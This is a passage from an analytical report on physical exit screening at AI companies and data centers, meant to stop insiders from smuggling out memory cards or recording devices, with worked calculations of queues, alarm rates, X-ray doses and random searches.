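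According to Focus Taiwan, Nanya's security staff noticed the visits by comparing the locations of wireless equipment with door records and activity logs from company computers. Tom's Hardware reports that the engineer had left the camera's Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switched on. A transmitter that appears in a restricted office at night, when the door records show only one person there, is strong evidence even if nobody has seen the device.

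This method identified the engineer but did not stop the filming. The camera went in three times over nine days, and prosecutors say it captured 32 image files containing trade secrets. The engineer left the company on April 15. 趙 reports that Nanya spent two weeks checking its records before it went to prosecutors in May, and that investigators seized the camera when they searched the engineer's home in June. The engineer confessed, and investigators found no sign that the material had reached anyone else.

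A memory card may well have left the building, since action cameras usually record onto one. Radio monitoring would not have revealed the card, because memory cards do not transmit. If the engineer had carried out only the card, staff would have had to rely on the door records and computer logs, or on a search.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches rooms for listening devices found one plugged into a USB port on the back of a television in a conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that executives often discussed confidential technical and commercial plans in that room. The FBI arrested an employee on October 9 and alleges that the employee planted the device.

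Forlini describes the sweep, the cameras and the limits that OpenAI placed on the employee's access, but does not mention any screening of people or bags at the entrance or exit, so the case is not evidence that a scanner failed. Screening would be much harder in an ordinary office than at the door of a server hall, because nearly everyone arrives at an office with a phone and a laptop.

Nzyme (2026), which makes software for monitoring wireless networks, matched the published photographs of the device to a $13.99 circuit board measuring 21 by 17.8 mm, with a microphone, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a memory card slot. If that match is right, the device has a little over twice the area of a microSD card. By the earlier metal detector formulas, one unbroken copper layer of that size would give about five times the signal of a card treated as an unbroken layer, but only about a twentieth of a coin's.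 Further copper layers and a metal cover over the radio would increase the signal. A portal set to ignore loose change could still miss the board.

Nzyme believes that its software would have detected the device very early. That is plausible if the device was transmitting, but the company sells the software and had not examined the device. Nzyme also says that somebody may have planned to collect the memory card by hand, without using Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. According to the Justice Department, someone used a chatbot account associated with the employee's spouse to ask about encrypting "the SD card", which suggests that the design included one. If the radio was off, radio monitoring would not detect the device, and a physical sweep or a search at the door would have to find it or its card.

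On or about October 5, OpenAI's security staff opened a bag that the employee had allegedly left unattended in another room and found a second, similar recorder along with the employee's wallet and ID. Searching the bag by hand worked, though the staff already knew what the first device looked like. They found the second recorder inside the offices about five days after the first discovery, and nobody has said publicly when it entered the building.

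OpenAI says it has no indication that the employee improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. The case is about conversations, for which the important check is on the way in, whereas someone stealing weights on a card has to get past the check on the way out.

### What a case can and cannot show

A confirmed case shows that a device could be carried past the checks at one site at one time. These three visits show that a camera could get past Nanya's entry check, but not that one could get past the check at another company with a different machine or different guards.

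Cases also show people adapting to the controls they expect. VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China* reports that a Samsung researcher copied about 600 steps of a chip manufacturing process into a company notebook by hand, believing that copying files or taking photographs would be easily detected. A machine that finds every memory card would not have stopped this. Model weights are far too large to write down, but a description of how a company trains its models could fit in a notebook.

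Reported cases cannot show how often a route works. The three entries at Nanya were not a fair test of the gate, because if it had caught a camera on the first visit, the attempt would probably have ended and might never have reached the press. Even in a fair test, three misses in a row would be compatible with a gate that catches 63 percent of such cameras.

News reports can understate how well gates detect storage media because they leave out people whom companies catch and deal with quietly. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 employees at each of two sites try to smuggle out a memory card. The gate at the first site catches 60 and the gate at the second catches 10, and neither company publicizes these cases. If one in ten of those who get through is later found out and appears in the news, the first site produces four published cases and the second produces nine. The gate failed in all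 13, so the published cases would suggest a detection rate of zero at both sites, although the first gate catches six times as many people as the second. Seizure counts, such as those of SIM cards in British prisons, have the opposite bias because they leave out items that were missed.

Some thefts stay hidden for years. Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, allegedly took classified material for at least a decade, according to the South China Morning Post's *NSA contractor thought to have stolen classified material the old-fashioned way*. Investigators searching his home seized thousands of printed pages and several terabytes of data on dozens of computers and other devices. They believed that much of the material had left before the NSA tightened its controls in response to Snowden. Any count of known NSA thefts made before the investigation would have missed all of it.

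## Screening a whole shift: queues, searches and repeated doses

A scanner that needs 1.5 seconds per scan can't screen 40 people a minute, because most of the time at a checkpoint goes to emptying pockets, getting into position and searching people after alarms. If slow screening causes a long queue, guards may hurry their searches and managers may make the machine less sensitive, and either can weaken detection.

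Suppose 300 people leave a data center within 15 minutes at the end of a shift. That is 20 a minute, or 1,200 an hour. Suppose also that every alarm leads to a 90-second secondary search.

### Scan time and throughput

Throughput is the number of people a checkpoint can screen in a given time. Hägele and colleagues give a scan time of 1.5 seconds for the QPS201, in which people stand still. For the QPS Walk2000, which people walk through, they give a throughput of up to 750 people an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds.

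The standing scanner probably has the lower throughput of the two, because each person has to step in, get into position, wait for the result and step out. If this takes 10 seconds, the scanner handles 360 people an hour. Making the scan itself instant would raise this only to about 420.

Paulter's 2003 standard for portal metal detectors includes a test of how soon a portal can detect a second object after the first. A robot carries a test object through the portal, pushing a handgun replica ahead of it. The robot leaves the replica on the far side, pauses, and brings the test object back. The pause starts at 2 seconds and gets 0.1 seconds shorter each time until the portal misses the returning object. Testers do this at three heights, take the longest pause at which the portal failed, add 0.1 seconds, and divide 60 by the result to get a rate per minute.

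A portal that first fails at 0.9 seconds therefore gets a rating of 60 people a minute. The formula counts only the pause between passes, and each pass takes another second, so even the robot would manage only 30 passes a minute. The rating measures how quickly the electronics recover and includes no time for taking off belts or dealing with alarms.

Figures for complete airport lanes are much lower. In *Need a Portable Container Screening Checkpoint?*, 2M Technology, which sells checkpoints, lists rates that it says TSA has validated. The table shows how many lanes or machines the example shift would need at each rate.

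| Equipment | People an hour | Number needed for 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Portal rated at 60 a minute | 3,600 | 1 |
| Walk-through millimeter-wave scanner | 750 | 2 |
| Standing scanner, 10 seconds a person | 360 | 4 |
| Airport lane, X-ray and metal detector | 150–250 | 5–8 |
| Airport lane, CT and body scanner | 250–400 | 3–5 |
| Airport lane for pre-approved travelers | 400–600 | 2–3 |

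Data center employees carry less than airline passengers and know the routine, so they should pass through screening faster than the standard airport rates. But the faster rates for pre-approved travelers are a poor guide for a site looking for memory cards. GAO reported in 2014 that these passengers could keep their shoes, belts and light jackets on and leave laptops in their bags. A sensitive checkpoint would need people to remove many of those items.

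The slowest step sets the pace of the checkpoint. TSA's *Checkpoint Requirements and Planning Guide* (2018) warns that the identity check can become the bottleneck at an airport. At a data center, it could be a mantrap. If a mantrap lets one person through every 15 seconds, a shift of 300 people needs 75 minutes to leave, however fast the scanner is.

### How a queue builds up

If people arrive faster than a checkpoint can screen them, the queue grows by the difference. In the example shift, a checkpoint that can screen 18 people a minute falls behind by 2 people a minute, so 30 people are waiting after 15 minutes. The last of them waits another 1.7 minutes.

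| Capacity (people a minute) | Queue after 15 minutes | Wait of the last person | Waiting time of all 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 30 | 1.7 minutes | 4 hours |
| 15 | 75 | 5 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| 12.5 (one walk-through scanner) | 112 | 9 minutes | 22.5 hours |
| 6 (one standing scanner) | 210 | 35 minutes | 87.5 hours |

A small shortfall does little harm if it lasts only 15 minutes, but if people kept arriving at 20 a minute for an hour, the checkpoint with a capacity of 18 a minute would have 120 people waiting. Real queues are also somewhat longer than the table shows because people leave in groups, so some people wait even when capacity equals the average arrival rate.

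A site can also start from the longest wait it will accept, as the planning model in the Transportation Research Board's *Airport Passenger Terminal Planning and Design* does for airports. For the example shift, the necessary capacity is

people a minute = 300 / (15 + longest wait in minutes).

A 2-minute limit on waits requires a capacity of 17.6 people a minute, and a 5-minute limit requires 15. GAO reported in 2018 that American airport officials had to notify a TSA operations center when an event such as an equipment failure pushed standard-lane waits above 30 minutes. With one standing scanner, the last people in the example shift would wait more than 30 minutes every day.

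The queue also needs space. TSA recommends 600 square feet of queuing space for each lane, enough for about 60 people at 10 square feet each. The 112 people waiting for a single walk-through scanner would need nearly twice that much space.

### How many people must do the searching

Secondary searches can cause a second queue behind the machine. The average number of searchers at work is

searchers = people a minute × alarm rate × minutes per search.

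Almost every alarm in the example is false, so the false alarm rate can be used as the alarm rate. At 20 percent, the formula gives 20 × 0.20 × 1.5 = 6 searchers. At 5 percent it gives 1.5, so the site needs two. At the 40 percent alarm rate in the Australian airport trial, the site would need 12.

Six searchers need the full 15 minutes to do 60 searches of 90 seconds each. The shift produces more than 60 alarms on almost half of all days, so a seventh searcher would be useful. Two searchers have more slack at a 5 percent alarm rate, because they can do 20 searches in 15 minutes and more than 20 alarms occur on fewer than one day in ten.

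A site that hires searchers on the basis of a vendor's false alarm rate can end up with too few. If it expects 5 percent and employs two searchers, but the real rate is 20 percent, they finish only 20 of the 60 searches in the first 15 minutes, and the last person waits another half hour. Managers would then have a strong reason to raise the detection threshold.

The searches need their own space and staff. Suppose one guard runs the machine at 3 seconds a person and also does every search while the queue waits. At a 20 percent false alarm rate, each person takes an average of 3 + 0.20 × 90 = 21 seconds, and the shift takes 105 minutes to leave. At 5 percent, the average is 7.5 seconds and the shift takes about 38 minutes.

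Some sites let people remove a belt or watch after an alarm and go through again. This saves searches but uses up machine capacity. If 20 people arrive each minute and 20 percent of them make a second pass, the machine has to handle 24 passes a minute.

Having people empty their pockets and take off their belts before screening avoids many of these alarms, but it takes time too. If this takes 30 seconds per person, 10 people will be doing it at any moment, so the site needs at least 10 places at the tables. With enough places, people can prepare side by side without slowing the machine. TSA says that coaching people while they wait can substantially reduce screening time. Coaching may help less at a data center, where most people already know what to take off.

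### Waits at warehouse and store exits

Court cases over unpaid time provide some of the few publicly available figures on how long employees wait at exit checks. These figures vary greatly, and most come from people with a stake in the result.

Two warehouse workers in Nevada alleged that waiting and screening took roughly 25 minutes a day, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk* (2014). At the end of each day, employees removed items such as wallets, keys and belts and walked through metal detectors. The courts ruled without testing the 25-minute figure, but it is plausible for a large shift. In the example, the last person would wait 25 minutes if the checkpoint handled 7.5 people a minute.

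Apple store employees in California estimated that exit searches took 5 to 20 minutes, and some reported up to 45 minutes on the busiest days, according to the Supreme Court of California's *Frlekin v. Apple Inc.* (2020). Employees had to find a manager or guard, open their bags and have the serial numbers of their Apple devices checked against a record. The wait depended on whether a manager or guard was free.

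The only measurements among these figures come from a study that Nike commissioned for a similar case. A consultant observed 1,662 exits at 15 of Nike's California stores in late 2016, according to *Rodriguez v. Nike Retail Services, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017). Employees did not wait in 60.5 percent of exits, and the average wait was 14.2 seconds. Bag checks averaged 7.5 seconds, and quick looks at people without bags averaged 3.1 seconds. Waiting and inspection together averaged 18.5 seconds.

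The median wait was 4.7 seconds, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Rodriguez v. Nike Retail Services, Inc.* (2019), so a few long waits raised the average considerably. About one exit in 40 took two minutes or more.

The employee who sued argued that the study understated the waits, partly because it did not count time spent talking to a colleague as waiting for a check. Nike's store managers also remembered longer waits. One in San Francisco testified that when employees had to wait, it was usually for two to five minutes, compared with the study's average of 36 seconds for employees who waited. People may remember long waits better than short ones, but the study covered only two days, so neither source is conclusive.

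The Nike figures can't be used to plan a search for memory cards. A guard who spends 7.5 seconds on a bag may notice a pair of shoes but would probably miss a microSD card. The more useful finding is that employees spent more time waiting for a manager or guard than being checked, a delay that a faster machine would not have removed.

### One real alarm in 6,250

Now suppose that one exit in 100,000 involves a stolen memory card, that the machine detects 80 percent of cards, and that its false alarm rate is 5 percent. In 100,000 exits, the machine gives an average of 0.8 real alarms and 5,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is

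pD / (pD + (1 − p)F) = 0.000008 / (0.000008 + 0.05) ≈ 1/6,250,

where p is the share of exits with a card, D the detection probability and F the false alarm rate.

The example shift produces about 15 alarms a day, and a real one would occur about once every 417 shifts. If two searchers divide the work and each works 230 shifts a year, each will search someone after a real alarm about once every three and a half years.

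Even with a better machine, almost all alarms would be false. With perfect detection, one alarm in 5,000 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would help more, but still only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real.

Hägele and colleagues argue that guards tire of repetitive work and scanners do not. That is a good reason to let software read the scans, but guards still have to search people after an alarm. Airport X-ray screeners miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Guards who search people at a door may well do the same, since thousands of searches that find only zippers and forgotten coins give them reason to expect another harmless item.

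Queues also give guards a reason to rush. If they cut each search from 90 seconds to 30, two guards can search as many people as six did before, and the queue disappears. The log looks much the same, because almost nobody they search has a card. Nobody would notice that the searches had got worse unless a card later turned up somewhere else.

Covert tests give guards more real cards to find and also measure how well they search. If the site sends a tester through with a memory card on one exit in 500, or roughly three times in every five shifts, about one alarm in 32 would now come from a card, assuming the same detection and false alarm rates. Over 250 shifts, the site would run 150 tests, and the machine would alarm on about 120 of them. Those alarms would be enough to estimate the share of cards that guards find after an alarm to within about 10 percentage points.

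### The yearly X-ray dose

Metal detectors and millimeter-wave scanners do not use ionizing radiation, the kind that can damage DNA, so frequent passes do not add to a person's radiation dose. However, Paulter's standard requires manuals for walk-through metal detectors to warn that they may affect personal medical devices. According to TSA, airports typically take passengers with pacemakers around the machines and straight to a secondary search. At a data center, an employee with a pacemaker might need such a search every day, so the site should agree on a procedure in advance.

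Each screening by an X-ray body scanner adds to a person's total radiation dose. The American standard for these machines, ANSI/HPS N43.17 (2009), sets limits in microsieverts (µSv), a unit of radiation dose that accounts for its effect on the body. Scanners for general use may give at most 0.25 µSv per screening, and those for limited use may give up to 10 µSv. With either type, a facility may give one person no more than 250 µSv in 12 months.

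An employee who works 230 days a year and is scanned on the way in and out has 460 screenings a year. The table compares the doses if each screening gives the maximum for its type of scanner.

| Screening pattern | Screenings a year | General use, 0.25 µSv | Limited use, 10 µSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit only | 230 | 58 µSv | 2,300 µSv |
| Entry and exit | 460 | 115 µSv | 4,600 µSv |
| Entry and exit, plus one break outside | 920 | 230 µSv | 9,200 µSv |

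Two passes a day through a general-use scanner give an employee 115 µSv a year, which is 46 percent of the 250 µSv limit and about two weeks of the natural background radiation that an average American receives. If employees also leave for lunch, four screenings a day use up 92 percent of the limit, and repeating one in ten because of unclear images would take the total over it.

A limited-use scanner at its maximum dose would reach the yearly limit after 25 screenings, or less than three weeks of two passes a day, so a site can't use one on everyone every day. To fit 460 screenings within the limit, each would have to give no more than 0.54 µSv. This matters for memory cards because only transmission scanners can show a card deep inside the body, and some of them give more than 0.25 µSv per scan. A buyer therefore needs to know the dose at the setting that makes a card visible, which may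 be higher than the lowest dose on the data sheet.

A limited-use scanner could still be suitable for a random sample. If the site scans employees on 5 percent of exits, each employee will average 11.5 scans a year, or 115 µSv at the maximum dose per scan. Some employees will get more scans by chance, so the site has to record each person's total and stop scanning anyone before their total reaches the limit.

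### Staggered shifts, site clothing and lockers

The warehouse workers in Nevada suggested adding screeners and staggering the ends of shifts. Spreading the 300 departures evenly over 45 minutes cuts the flow to 6.7 people a minute, which one walk-through scanner can handle. At a 20 percent false alarm rate, the site then needs two searchers at a time instead of six.

Staggering departures means fewer guards need to be on duty at once, but they still have to search 60 people, which takes a total of 90 minutes. It works only if people leave steadily. If three groups of 100 leave 15 minutes apart and each group rushes out within 5 minutes, people still arrive at 20 a minute. With one walk-through scanner, the last person in each group waits 3 minutes.

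Pocketless clothing supplied by the site reduces the number of searches because it removes many of the zippers, buttons and folds that cause false alarms. If the false alarm rate fell from 20 to 5 percent, guards would search 45 fewer people per shift. The clothing would also leave fewer places to carry a card, and software or guards could learn what the same garment normally looks like. Shoes, underwear and the body would still cause some alarms.

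For this to work, people have to go through the scanner in the site's clothing and change afterward. If they change first, their own zippers and pockets will complicate the scan again. The queue can also move to where people change. If changing takes 3 minutes, 60 people will be changing at any moment while the example shift leaves.

Lockers are simpler, because employees who leave their phones, keys, belts and bags in them before entering the secure area have nothing to take off or unpack at the exit. The benefit depends on how many people bring things with them, which managers may not know. According to the Supreme Court of California, Apple's managers estimated that 30 percent of store employees brought a bag to work, while employees said that nearly all did. A site should count bags before it decides how many lockers or X-ray machines to buy.

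Lockers also make exit searches less confusing. If nobody may bring a storage device into the secure area, a guard who finds one at the exit doesn't have to work out whether it was allowed. Sites will still need exceptions for medical devices and approved tools.

### Random full searches

A random full search does not depend on a machine's alarm, so it can find a card that the machine never detects. If a site searches a share r of people and each search finds a card with probability s, the chance of catching someone who carries a card out on n occasions is

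1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ.

The table assumes that a full search finds 80 percent of cards. That is optimistic for an object 1 mm thick, so a site should measure the rate with its own testers.

| Share of exits searched | One exit with a card | Five exits | Twenty exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 4% | 18% | 56% |
| 10% | 8% | 34% | 81% |
| 20% | 16% | 58% | 97% |

Random searches are much more likely to catch people who carry cards out repeatedly. Snowden's memoir describes several trips with memory cards. At a 5 percent search rate, someone making five trips would have an 18 percent chance of being caught. But a thief who can fit everything on one 2TB card needs only one trip, which carries a 4 percent risk. Limiting how much data anyone can copy in a day would make random searches more effective, because a thief would have to make more trips.

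Even a low risk of being caught may deter an employee who would lose a career and possibly go to prison. The calculation does not include this effect, which is hard to measure because nobody counts the thefts that people decide not to attempt.

If each full search lasts 5 minutes, searching 5 percent of the example shift takes 75 minutes, more than three times the total for the 90-second searches that a 5 percent false alarm rate causes. A site could reduce this time by searching fewer people more thoroughly. Searching 5 percent with an 80 percent chance of finding a card gives the same protection as searching 10 percent with a 40 percent chance.

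A random number generator should choose whom to search, because guards may avoid choosing senior colleagues or people they know. The choice also has to come after a person can no longer go back inside. If people can turn back when they see they have been chosen, guards mostly search those with nothing to hide.

### Remote checkpoints and quiet server halls

The example of 300 people suits a large office or a whole campus better than a server hall. Hägele and colleagues note that very few people visit a data center's server rooms each day, although the rooms need security around the clock. Staffing one guard post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, the work of nearly five full-time guards.

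The remote checkpoint built around the QPS201 spreads this cost over several sites, but a mobile guard has to drive out after each alarm. With 20 exits a day, a site needs about one visit a day at a 5 percent false alarm rate and four at 20 percent. If the guard takes 30 minutes to arrive, each person who sets off an alarm has to wait that long.

Remote screening would be unworkable for the 300-person shift even at a 5 percent alarm rate, because 15 people would be waiting for the mobile guard within 15 minutes. A second scan would clear only some of them.

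The remote checkpoint as described opens the door to the facility only after a clean scan. To stop someone from leaving with a stolen memory card, the door must also stay closed to people on the way out until they have a clean scan, but it must still open in a fire. The site therefore needs a way to screen people after an evacuation, or at least to keep them together until guards can screen them.

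A guard on site makes slow, sensitive screening much more practical. At a hall that people leave 20 times a day, a guard post staffed 24 hours a day has 1.2 hours of guard time per exit. A sensitive machine with a 40 percent false alarm rate would lead to 8 searches a day, or 12 minutes of work. The guard could instead search everyone for 5 minutes, which would take 100 minutes a day. The same search for the 300-person shift would take 25 hours.

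With so few people, guards might never see a real theft. If one exit in 100,000 involved a stolen card, a hall with 20 exits a day would have one theft about every 14 years. A weekly covert test would cost little and would put a card in about one exit in 140.

Traffic at a server hall can also rise when construction crews or technicians installing new racks leave in large groups. On those days, managers should bring in more guards or schedule departures, and keep the machine at its usual setting. Otherwise, the checkpoint would be least sensitive on the days when the most outsiders are in the building.

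Strict screening at the server hall door protects the data only if people cannot copy it elsewhere. If engineers can write model weights to a card at their desks, the card never passes through the hall. The site must then block such copying or screen everyone who leaves the offices, which brings back the 300-person queue.
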